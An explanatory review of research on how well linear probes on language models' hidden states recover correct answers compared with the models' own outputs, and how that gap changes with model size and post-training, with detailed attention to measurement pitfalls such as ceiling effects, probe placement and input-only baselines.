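# How the gap between what language models encode and what they say changes with size and post-training

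## What the gap is and the ways it can change

When a large language model answers a question, it computes many internal numbers, which anyone with access to the model can record. Researchers often find that a simple classifier trained on these numbers picks out the correct answer to questions the model gets wrong. The knowledge gap is the difference between how well such a classifier identifies correct answers and how well the model gives them. When the gap is wide, a test of the model's answers underestimates what the model has stored. A wide gap also matters for honesty, because the model gives answers that conflict with information it contains.

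The claim that models encode truths they do not state goes back to Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that training can make a model's output diverge from the truth. A model that imitates human writing picks up common misconceptions, and a model that is rewarded for text people like may learn errors that its raters miss. Truth is still useful for predicting text, so the network may still represent it internally.

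Burns and colleagues gave a model each yes–no question twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". Without using labelled answers, they then searched for a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to one, without giving both a probability of one half. Averaged over five models, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, a small improvement on the 67.2% for the models' own recalibrated answers. The difference was larger for one model, UnifiedQA, when the prompt opened with a run of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the internal method stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues also expected that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because they blamed the training objective rather than a lack of ability.

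### Hidden states, probes and scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) called a hidden state for every token. A token's hidden state can draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model can pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling.

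*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether a layer's states revealed properties like sentence length or grammatical category. To probe for truth in the same way, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token. The researcher then fits a set of weights so that the weighted sum of the state's numbers is high for true statements and low for false ones, and tests those weights on statements left out of the fitting. The probe is linear because it is only a weighted sum, and fitting it does not change the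 model.

Most studies score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case (such as a true statement) above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, a perfect ranking is 1 and a perfectly reversed ranking is 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change with the threshold used to separate "true" from "false".

Some studies use d′ instead, a measure from the psychology of perception that expresses how far apart two classes lie in standard deviations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, computes it from the AUROC:

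d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.92 gives about 2. A negative d′ means the order is reversed. At a perfect AUROC, d′ would be infinite, so Laubrock caps it at a value that depends on the number of test items.

### From base model to assistant

Models differ in size and in how far their training has gone. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Pretraining also supplies most of the model's knowledge of the world, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*. All later training is called post-training and usually happens in stages.

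Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference training then pushes it towards replies that people favour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, people compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well with the reward model. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected replies. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also needs no learned reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as using a fixed, rule-based checker to score the output, which suits problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

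The stages differ a good deal in scale. Tülu 3, a fully published recipe, used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and only about ten thousand prompts for RLVR, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Later reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 used far more reinforcement learning. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models, nine for Kimi K3, and then merge their skills into one model.

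Companies do not publish the full training process of leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so studies that compare stages rely on open models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released 7B and 32B models together with the version saved at the end of each stage: base, SFT, DPO and RLVR. They also released RL-Zero, a branch that applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT first. With saved versions like these, researchers can test one model with the same questions and the same kind of probe at several points in its training.

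### Three places to read an answer

Researchers can read a model's answer from its hidden states with a probe, from the ranking of candidate answers in its output probabilities, or from the text it generates. These three readings can disagree badly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, and in the other half a single change of meaning had broken the inference.

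The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its text was right exactly half the time and carried no information. The output probabilities looked quite different. The model gave YES a higher score than NO on every problem, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid, and that margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. A linear probe on the hidden states, tested on logical structures it had not met in training, reached 0.964. (Not at every layer: through the fourth layer a probe did little better than chance, and it levelled off only around the sixteenth.)

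The size of the gap in this model depends on which output the probe is compared with. The probe beats the generated text by 0.46 but the output probabilities by only 0.08. Most of the information missing from the text was present in the output probabilities, but the decision threshold was badly placed. When Villuri and colleagues moved it, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They use the same comparison to diagnose why a model's answers are at chance. If the output probabilities rank the answers well, the threshold is at fault. If only the probe does, the model computes the answer but doesn't use it in its output. If neither does, there is probably nothing to recover, or at least nothing a linear probe can find.

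Some loss on the way to the text is unavoidable. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, write Z for the correct answer, R for the final hidden state, S for the scores of the candidate answers and Ẑ for the candidate with the top score. The model computes S from R, and Ẑ from S, so each step can lose information about Z but cannot add any:

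H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

H stands for the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains when the quantity after the bar is known. Their example is a model that chooses between two answers, each correct half the time. The first answer's score is always 0. The second answer's score is −2 when the first answer is correct and −1 when the second is. The model always picks the first answer, so it is wrong half the time, even though the correct answer can always be read from the second score. A probe on the hidden state would look much more accurate than the model here, but it would find nothing that the output scores lacked. The inequality describes an ideal reader, whereas a real probe learns from a limited number of examples and may well do worse than the output scores.

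A model does not necessarily use a fact that a probe can decode from it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) deleted some of a model's internal features. Up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped when they deleted features that both a truth probe and the model's output relied on, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random features.

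### Knowledge as a share of correctly ranked pairs

Comparing a probe with generated text is awkward, because the one produces scores and the other a single string of words that may change with the phrasing of the question or the method of decoding. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, get round this by measuring both sides in the same way. They take a question, a set of correct answers (including different wordings of the same one) and a set of plausible wrong answers, and form every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. A scoring function assigns a number to each answer. The model's knowledge of the question, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

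K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

An external scoring function may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use its hidden states. In their terms, a model has hidden knowledge when some internal function gives a higher average K over a set of facts than every external function, by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and there are five candidate answers, two correct and three wrong. The scores in this example are invented.

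| Answer | Correct? | External score (output probability) | Internal score (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | no | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The city of Canberra | yes | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Perth | no | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. Externally, "Canberra" scores above Melbourne and Perth but below Sydney, and "The city of Canberra" scores above only Perth, so K is 3/6, or 0.50. The model would most likely generate "Sydney". Internally, "Canberra" scores above all three wrong answers and "The city of Canberra" scores above two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The gap in K is 0.33, or 67% of the external value. Gekhman and colleagues report their gaps in this relative form.

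K is similar to AUROC, which also counts correctly ordered pairs, but AUROC usually pools cases from a whole dataset, while K compares answers to the same question. A probe that only detects which questions are easy could therefore have a decent AUROC across a dataset, but this ability would not raise its K.

The study tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers from the model, and added the true answer if the model had not produced it. Another language model marked the answers as right or wrong. The three external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability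 that the model called the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 separate questions, nearly all of which the model could answer. This training gave the probe some advantage, because the external scores used no labelled examples.

The probe scored higher than the external measures for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, but 57% higher for Gemma and only 14% higher for Llama. In all three models the best external score came from checking, and this score is largely why Llama's gap was small. Llama's gap was considerably larger when the probe was compared with the plain probability of generating the answer. A model can apparently be much better at recognizing a correct answer than at producing it.

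One of the real questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. K was 3/8 when answers were scored by their probability, 5/8 when they were scored by checking, and 8/8 when they were scored by the probe. The probe ranked every pair correctly even though the true answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. In 7.2% of questions on average, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although no sample contained a correct answer and the model gave the true one a probability below 1%.

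Gekhman and colleagues tested only one size from each family, the largest they could run, and only after instruction tuning, so their results cannot show how the gap changes with size or post-training. Gemma and Llama also differ in training data, methods and architecture, so the difference between 57% and 14% cannot be attributed to size or to any stage of post-training.

### How a gap can change

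To find a trend, one has to compare models of different sizes, or one model before and after further training. In such comparisons, the gap alone is a poor guide to what happened. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10 in each row of this table, which again uses invented scores.

| What changed | Probe, before and after | Answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The answers improved | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
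| The probe got worse | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Both moved together | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.80 |
| The probe was at its ceiling and the answers caught up | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.70 → 0.90 |

The first row is what most people would hope a narrower gap means. The second is a problem for anyone using probes to check on a model, because the answers are no better and the internal signal has become harder to read. Whether it looks harder to read can depend on whether the researcher fits a new probe to the changed model or reuses the old one. The difference between probe and answers is not enough to distinguish these two cases. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of what 18 open models store about mythological figures, found a gap that shrank within every model family but never closed, which on its own is consistent with any of the four rows.

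Laubrock's tests on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are an example of the last row. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones with accuracy at or near the maximum in every model, base or post-trained. Several base models still judged the statements poorly, and post-training fixed their answers. The gap closed because the answers improved, but probes already near maximum accuracy could not have detected any improvement in the internal representation.

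The gap can also widen while the model's answers improve, if a probe's accuracy improves faster. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, through its pretraining. In each trial, the model saw six names, each paired with a task, and had to give the task for one of the names. Early in training it got 330 of 400 trials wrong, and a probe found the right task in 75 of those errors. By the end it got 272 wrong, and a probe found the right task in 225 of them.

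## How to measure the gap so that models can be compared

A flaw in the test does little harm to a comparison between models if it affects them all equally. But if it affects small models more than large ones, it makes the measured gap change with size even when the real gap doesn't. Several routine choices have uneven effects like this, including the wording of the prompt and the number of examples used to train the probe.

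### The same question for the probe and the model

The cleanest design gives the probe and the model the same prompt. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) used it with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer and trained a linear probe to pick the correct option from it, while the model chose among the same options. On four of five knowledge benchmarks, the probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the model's. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probe scored about 20 points higher than the model in both cases.

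Even with a shared prompt, the probe has an advantage because it has learned from labelled examples of the test. On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. Llama chose it 13–27% of the time and the probe 38–51%. The probe may have detected from the hidden state that the question had no clear answer. It may also have learned from its training labels that "undetermined" is often right, information the model was not given.

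Where a researcher applies the probe also matters. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, studied 16 open models from 0.6B to 14B on eleven tasks about the letters in English words, such as naming a word's last letter or counting how often a letter occurs. They applied one probe at the word's own tokens, in a sentence that only mentioned the word (such as "cat"), and another at the end of a prompt that asked for the letter.

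Probes on the word's own tokens found its last letter well in every model, and size made no reliable difference. Probes at the end of the question did better in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, a probe there found the last letter 80% of the time, compared with 85% at the word itself, while in the 14B Phi-4 the figures were 98% and 89%. Asking the question added a signal that grew with model size in all four tasks where the answer depended strongly on being asked. For the last letter, the added accuracy rose by about 0.13 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The growth came entirely from the later layers. In the first quarter of the network, the signal was about as strong in small models as in large ones.

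Acharya and colleagues cannot tell whether the late signal reflects new computation, information gathered from several tokens of the word, or a change of format that suits a linear probe. Whatever the cause, the probe's position affects how the measured gap changes with model size. The internal score barely changes with size when the probe is at the word, so the gap narrows as answers improve, but at the end of the question the score rises along with the answers and the gap may not narrow at all.

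Some studies score the probe only on questions that the model gets wrong. The model's accuracy on these is zero by construction, as Ravulapalli and Chadha note, and the set of questions changes from model to model. A small model's errors include many easy questions, while a large model's errors are mostly on hard ones. Error-only scores also leave out the questions that the model gets right and the probe gets wrong. In the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B misjudged 82 of 1,200 problems, and a probe judged 52 of those (63.4%) correctly. Over the whole test, the probe was right 95.0% of the time and the model 93.2%, so the probe must have misjudged about 30 problems that the model got right.

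### How answer formats burden small models

Unlike a probe, the model has to follow an instruction and phrase a reply, and small models are worse at this. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses "task demands", a term from developmental psychology, for burdens unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a young child may look towards a named object months before being able to name it.

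Hu and Frank tested 13 base models, from 1B to 70B parameters, on easy and demanding versions of the same tests. In the easy version of a grammar test, they checked whether the model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, they showed the model both sentences and asked it to reply 1 or 2. For reasoning problems, the model chose between fixed answers in the easy version and produced its own answer in the demanding one.

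Models generally scored better on the easier version, and this advantage shrank with model size in grammar, word prediction and analogical reasoning. It also shrank within OLMo 7B as pretraining went on. But it was roughly flat across the Pythia models on most tests, and the effect of size was not statistically significant for trick problems with a tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank measured most of these differences in log odds, which stretch the scale near 100%, so ceiling effects are unlikely to explain the shrinking advantage.

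Both versions of each test used the model's outputs and no probe, and the gap between them still shrank with model size. A researcher comparing a probe with free text could find the same decline and mistake it for a change in how much of what models encode appears in their outputs.

Post-training teaches models to handle such formats, so it can narrow a gap in the same way, but the gap exists before post-training. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared direct probabilities with prompted grammar judgments across 101 languages and found that the direct measure scored higher in base models too. The effect of format can be large. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, models picked the right mythological figure from ten options 67% of the time but produced the name only 26% of the time.

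The logic test of Villuri and colleagues shows how much the choice of format can change a trend. They gave the same 1,200 problems to three sizes of Qwen3 and read the verdict in four ways. "Forced choice" means they took whichever of YES and NO scored higher, and the margin is the YES score minus the NO score.

| Reading | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
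| Forced choice (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Margin (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid conclusions, a bare YES or NO has an AUROC equal to its accuracy, so it is reasonable to subtract one row from another. As model size increases, the probe's lead over free text falls from 0.46 to 0.06, then rises to 0.14. The apparent rise at 8B occurs because 113 of that model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's lead over forced choice falls from 0.46 to 0.07 and then to 0.05. Its lead over the margin starts at only 0.08 and falls to 0.01 at both larger sizes.

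### How much of the gap needs internal access

The 0.6B model answered YES every time, but using its output scores instead of its text closed about five-sixths of the gap to the probe. For the 8B model, the probe's lead over the output-score margin was only 0.008 (95% interval 0 to 0.019), so access to the model's internals added almost nothing.

On average, the small model's margin lay 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold at which its answer would switch to NO. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average almost exactly to the threshold and raised accuracy to about 82%, but hardly improved the ranking. Villuri and colleagues then varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options in five models. Across the 90 versions with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the margin moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking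 changed far less. The same prompt can therefore work well for a 4B model and badly for a 0.6B one. A researcher who knows what share of the answers should be YES can adjust the threshold without labelled examples. Setting it at the median margin worked as well as fitting it to labels at 0.6B, and gave 94.7% accuracy at 8B.

A new threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking. When the 4B model had to reply "A" or "B" instead of YES or NO, its margin in one version had an AUROC of 0.03, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The model had apparently computed the correct verdict but matched it to the wrong letter.

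Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is also difficult because the two need different prompts. The base Qwen3-0.6B was also biased towards YES, which rules out preference training as the origin of the bias. But when Villuri and colleagues gave the post-trained 0.6B model the base model's prompt, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.60. A shared prompt handicaps one of the models, while separate prompts change the prompt along with the training, so it is probably best to report results from both setups.

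These were synthetic logic problems in English, and the prompt contained everything needed for the answer. Recalling facts may be different. Gekhman and colleagues reported that their probe had a 40% lead over the best output score, though only the probe had labelled examples to learn from.

A fairer test trains the same kind of classifier twice, once on the hidden state and once on the model's scores for the candidate answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B on their task of matching names to jobs. On 193 trials that the fully pretrained model got wrong, the classifier trained on hidden states was right 14.0% of the time and the one trained on output scores 18.1%, with no clear difference in their prediction losses. With only 20 training examples per answer, the test could have missed a modest advantage for the hidden state. The design is still the right one because both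 classifiers get the same labels.

### Baselines that see only the input

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but each kind of problem came from a different benchmark. When Sahoo and colleagues removed the effects of source, number of options and response length, accuracy dropped to chance.

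Villuri and colleagues checked for shortcuts by deleting the premises from their logic problems. Nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without the premises, yet a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when they were included. Many of the false conclusions contained a negation that made them implausible on their own. When the false conclusion instead used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the model had computed something from the premises, but less than the 0.962 suggested.

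They also had models write their own conclusions. In the 4B model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted which conclusions were correct better than a probe on the hidden states did (0.947 versus 0.818).

Acharya and colleagues include this check in every result. Their "word-only floor" is the best accuracy a predictor can reach from the word alone, using its length, the set of letters in it without their order, and any letter that the question mentions. For a word's last letter, always guessing the most common one is right 14.5% of the time, but the word-only predictor is right 55.2% of the time, presumably because a long word containing i, n and g tends to end in g.

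A floor like this can expose a false trend. Suppose a small model names the last letter correctly 20% of the time, a probe finds it 55% of the time, and a classifier with no access to the model also finds it 55% of the time. The 35-point gap between the probe and the model's answers is then not evidence of hidden knowledge. In a large model that answers 95% correctly, the gap would almost disappear, and a study that ignored the floor would report a decline in hidden knowledge that the small model may never have had.

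Counting tasks needed balanced items as well as a floor. In the first version, long words tended to have high counts, because a letter rarely occurs three times in a short word, and the probe beat the floor in only 2 of 16 models. Balancing word length was not enough, because about half of the items with a count of three asked about the letter e. After Acharya and colleagues also balanced the letters and the number of repeats, the probe beat the floor in 14 models.

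Another approach is to remove the shortcuts when writing the test. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses pairs of statements that differ only in the words that determine the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false partner names the Marine Corps instead. Each false answer is true of someone else, so a probe gains little from learning which answers sound likely.

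### Choosing the layer and the number of labels

The layer at which a probe best recovers an answer differs between models, so researchers usually fit probes at many layers and keep the most accurate one. If they choose it using the same questions on which they report its accuracy, the reported figure will be too high, partly because of chance. This overestimate can grow with model size, since larger models tend to have more layers to choose from.

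*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models identify who performs the action in sentences like "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). It used 48 items and reported the best probe across all layers and five combinations of tokens, which makes 140 probes for a model with 28 layers. Picking the best of so many probes inflates the score. If 140 independent classifiers guessed at random on 48 items, the best would get about 33 right, or 69%. The actual inflation is smaller because probes at neighbouring layers give similar results, and the best probe in one of the models reached only 60%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It can hardly explain their most striking result, in which Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase for 14 of 24 "promised"-type sentences while the best probe got all 24 right, but it could easily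 distort a comparison between two models that differ by three or four items.

Choosing the layer on separate questions avoids this bias. Gekhman and colleagues used a development set. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer separately in each round of training, which changed their AUROC by no more than 0.001. Acharya and colleagues tested 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, regardless of its depth, and found that picking the best layer on the test questions would have added 0.001 to 0.019 to their results. The bias is evidently small when the test is large. Ravulapalli and Chadha nevertheless set aside one of their plots because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy.

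The number of training labels has a much larger effect. Wu and Wei trained probes to recognize true statements in seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, with between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5. With a million labels, the error was 0.18 in the smallest model and 0.056 in the largest. The smallest model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error, and the largest needed only 240. In the curve that Wu and Wei fit, the share of the distance still to go after D labels is

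D₀ ÷ (D + D₀)

where D₀ is the number of labels needed to get halfway. With 2,000 labels, this puts the AUROC at about 0.56 in the 0.5B model and 0.90 in the 72B model. With a million, the figures are 0.82 and 0.94. A study that gave both models 2,000 labels would miss most of what the small one encodes, and it could easily report a gap that grows with size.

These numbers come from a large probe that reads every layer and token. Simple probes on the last token need fewer labels to approach their best accuracy, but their bias is in the same direction. This bias works against the one from task demands, which lowers the small model's accuracy when it answers but not its probe scores. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. The obvious safeguard is to train each probe on increasing numbers of labels until its accuracy levels off.

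### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a probe usually gets close to that limit before the model's answers do. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time in a small model and 99% in a large one, while the models' answers are right 60% and 90% of the time. The probe could gain at most 5 percentage points and the answers could gain 40, so almost any general improvement will shrink the gap between them.

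Log odds correct for this by stretching the scale near its ends. For an accuracy p, the log odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Answer accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Raw gap | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Log odds of probe | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| Log odds of answers | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Log-odds gap | 2.54 | 2.40 |
| Wrong answers per probe error | 8 | 10 |

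The raw gap falls by three-quarters, but the log-odds gap hardly changes. The ratio of errors rises, because the large model's answers are wrong ten times as often as its probe's predictions.

The raw gap is the right measure for practical questions, such as how badly a test of answers underestimates a model. It gives the number of extra correct verdicts that someone would get by reading the probe instead of the answer, which is 35 in every 100 for the small model and 9 for the large one. The log-odds gap is better for asking whether the relation between the internal signal and the answers has changed. It treats a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 as equal to a rise from 0.50 to 0.92, which is a convention. Error rates matter most for monitoring, where each mistake has consequences. They can also show progress that is hard to see in a bounded score. In Wu and Wei's results, AUROC seems to level off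 as models grow, but the error keeps falling by about 14% with each doubling of size.

Log odds are also unreliable near 100% accuracy. At 100% they are infinite, and Hu and Frank had to leave one model off a plot for a similar reason. Just below 100% they are very noisy. On a test of 100 questions, one extra mistake by the probe in the large model lowers its accuracy from 0.99 to 0.98 and its log odds by 0.70, five times the difference between 2.54 and 2.40. Measuring a log-odds trend near 100% accuracy therefore requires a large test and an uncertainty interval around each point.

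To guard against ceiling effects, Acharya and colleagues decided before collecting the data that they would not claim the last-letter gap had narrowed unless it clearly narrowed in log odds. The table gives the probe's lead over the model's forced choice, with three worked examples in the prompt, averaged separately over the three smallest and the three largest models. The correlations are with the logarithm of model size across all 16 models.

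| Task | Gap, smallest | Gap, largest | Correlation, raw | Correlation, log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 0.424 | 0.013 | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Most frequent letter | 0.135 | 0.076 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Word length | 0.237 | 0.039 | −0.63 | −0.65 |
| Letter at a given position | 0.029 | −0.004 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Letter before another | 0.078 | 0.140 | +0.62 | +0.58 |
| Count of a letter | 0.105 | 0.101 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
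| Count of different letters | 0.139 | 0.148 | −0.06 | −0.28 |

On the raw scale, the last-letter gap almost vanished in the largest models, where the probe was 99–100% accurate and the answers had caught up with it. In log odds, the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance, so Acharya and colleagues dropped the claim. The gap for word length narrowed on both scales, and the gap for the letter before another one grew on both. After correction for the number of tests, only the raw trend for the last letter remained significant, and the ceiling on accuracy explains that trend.

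The growing gap deserves extra caution, because on that task the probe beat the word-only floor in only half of the models. A moderate trend is also hard to detect with sixteen models, particularly when six are post-trained and ten are not. The results show that seven tasks about letters share no single trend, even in the same models and with the same kind of probe, but they do not prove that the gap is constant.

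A researcher can also leave out the models that have reached the ceiling. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in many languages, did this to check an effect of model size. Keeping only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English reduced the estimate from −0.265 to −0.188, so about 29% of the original effect came from the ceiling. The remaining models still ranged from 0.5B to 70B parameters, but the exclusion removed most of the models that could reason at length before answering. Harder questions would keep the strongest models in the comparison, as long as the smallest models could still answer some.

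## Whether larger models say more of what their hidden states encode

Within a model family, the gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers usually shrinks as the models get larger, mostly because the answers improve. The probe improves too, which slows the narrowing and helps explain why a gap remains in the largest models. As size increases, models soon match the probe when they only have to pick an option, but they lag far behind it when they have to produce a name themselves.

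### Multiple-choice answers in three sizes of Qwen3

Park and colleagues give the probe and the model the same prompt and the same options, so their figures are the easiest to interpret. Besides the Llama and Qwen2.5 models, they tested three sizes of Qwen3 on TruthfulQA. The gap here is the probe's accuracy minus the model's, in percentage points. The log odds and error ratios are calculated from the accuracies.

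| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 78.7% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Answer accuracy | 56.5% | 71.6% | 79.5% |
| Gap in points | 22.2 | 14.2 | 9.6 |
| Log-odds gap | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answers per probe error | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Between 4B and 32B, the accuracy of the models' answers rose by 23.0 points and the probe's accuracy rose by 10.4. The 32B model's answers are about as accurate (79.5%) as the probe on the 4B model (78.7%), so there would be no gap at 32B if the probe had not improved.

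The ceiling on accuracy only partly explains why the gap shrinks in larger models, because the gap also shrinks in log odds. At every size, the model still makes about twice as many mistakes as the probe, so replacing its answers with the probe's would remove about half of the 4B model's errors and nearly half of the 32B model's.

The trend comes from one benchmark and three models, but noise from the choice of wrong options is too small to explain it. When Park and colleagues resampled those options ten times for two other models, the standard deviation of the answers' accuracy was about 1.6 points.

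They also report that the probe and the model choose the same option more often as size increases, from 60% of the time at 4B to 82% at 32B. This agreement includes shared mistakes, so it is a weaker measure of unexpressed knowledge than the difference in accuracy.

Park and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may have widened the gap in the small Qwen3 models. A small model might absorb information this way without being able to turn it into answers. Distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was 28.8 points in Mistral 7B and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, which are not distilled.

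To test whether the model could use the signal, they adjusted the hidden state at one layer so that the model's choice would follow the probe's. At the stronger of two settings, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.4% in the 4B model and from 79.5% to 84.0% in the 32B model. These gains closed about a fifth of the gap in the 4B model and nearly half in the 32B model. The later layers can evidently use the signal, though the adjustment also gives the model whatever the probe learned from its labelled examples.

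This pattern does not carry over to mathematics. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the probe scored 46.7% in the 4B model and the model's answers scored 47.1%. In the 14B model, the probe scored 56.6% and the answers 63.5%. The answers improved faster than the probe here too, but they were already slightly more accurate than the probe in the 4B model. The probe is clearly missing something, since it does worse than the model itself, and pushing the 14B model towards the probe's choice lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

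### Recognizing a mythological name and producing it

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* covers more families and finds a much slower decline. The study tested 18 open models on 270 entities, which fill 27 roles in each of ten traditions, including Greek, Norse, Finnish and Mesopotamian. The roles, such as the supreme sky god, come from a standard index of folklore motifs.

The model reads a sentence such as "Thor embodies the role of the supreme sky god", and a linear probe on the hidden states of the name predicts which of the ten cultures the name belongs to. The output test is a free-text question such as "In Norse mythology, what is the name of the supreme sky god?" An entity counts as correct if the model answers most of five phrasings of the question correctly.

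In Llama 3, the probe's accuracy rises from 0.79 at 1.2B to 0.83 at 3.2B and 0.88 at 8B. The output's accuracy rises from 0.09 to 0.18 and 0.25, so the gap falls from 0.70 to 0.65 and 0.63. The output improves by 0.16, but the gap falls by only 0.07 because the probe also improves by 0.09. In Phi-4, Yi 1.5 and Qwen2.5, the gap likewise falls by only 0.07 or 0.08 between the smallest and largest model, and it doesn't disappear in any family.

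The effect of size is less clear for Gemma 4, because the study gives two output scores for its 31B model. The gap falls from 0.34 to 0.26 using the score in the main results (0.43), but only to 0.33 using the score in the comparison of sizes (0.36).

These gaps partly reflect a difference in tasks rather than unexpressed knowledge. The probe is given the name and predicts the culture, while the model is given the culture and has to produce the name. Someone can know that Thor is Norse without being able to name the god who fills a given role in Norse mythology. The answer key also makes the model's task harder, because it lists Thor as the Norse sky god although the study notes that Odin is the chief one. A model that answers "Odin" is presumably marked wrong.

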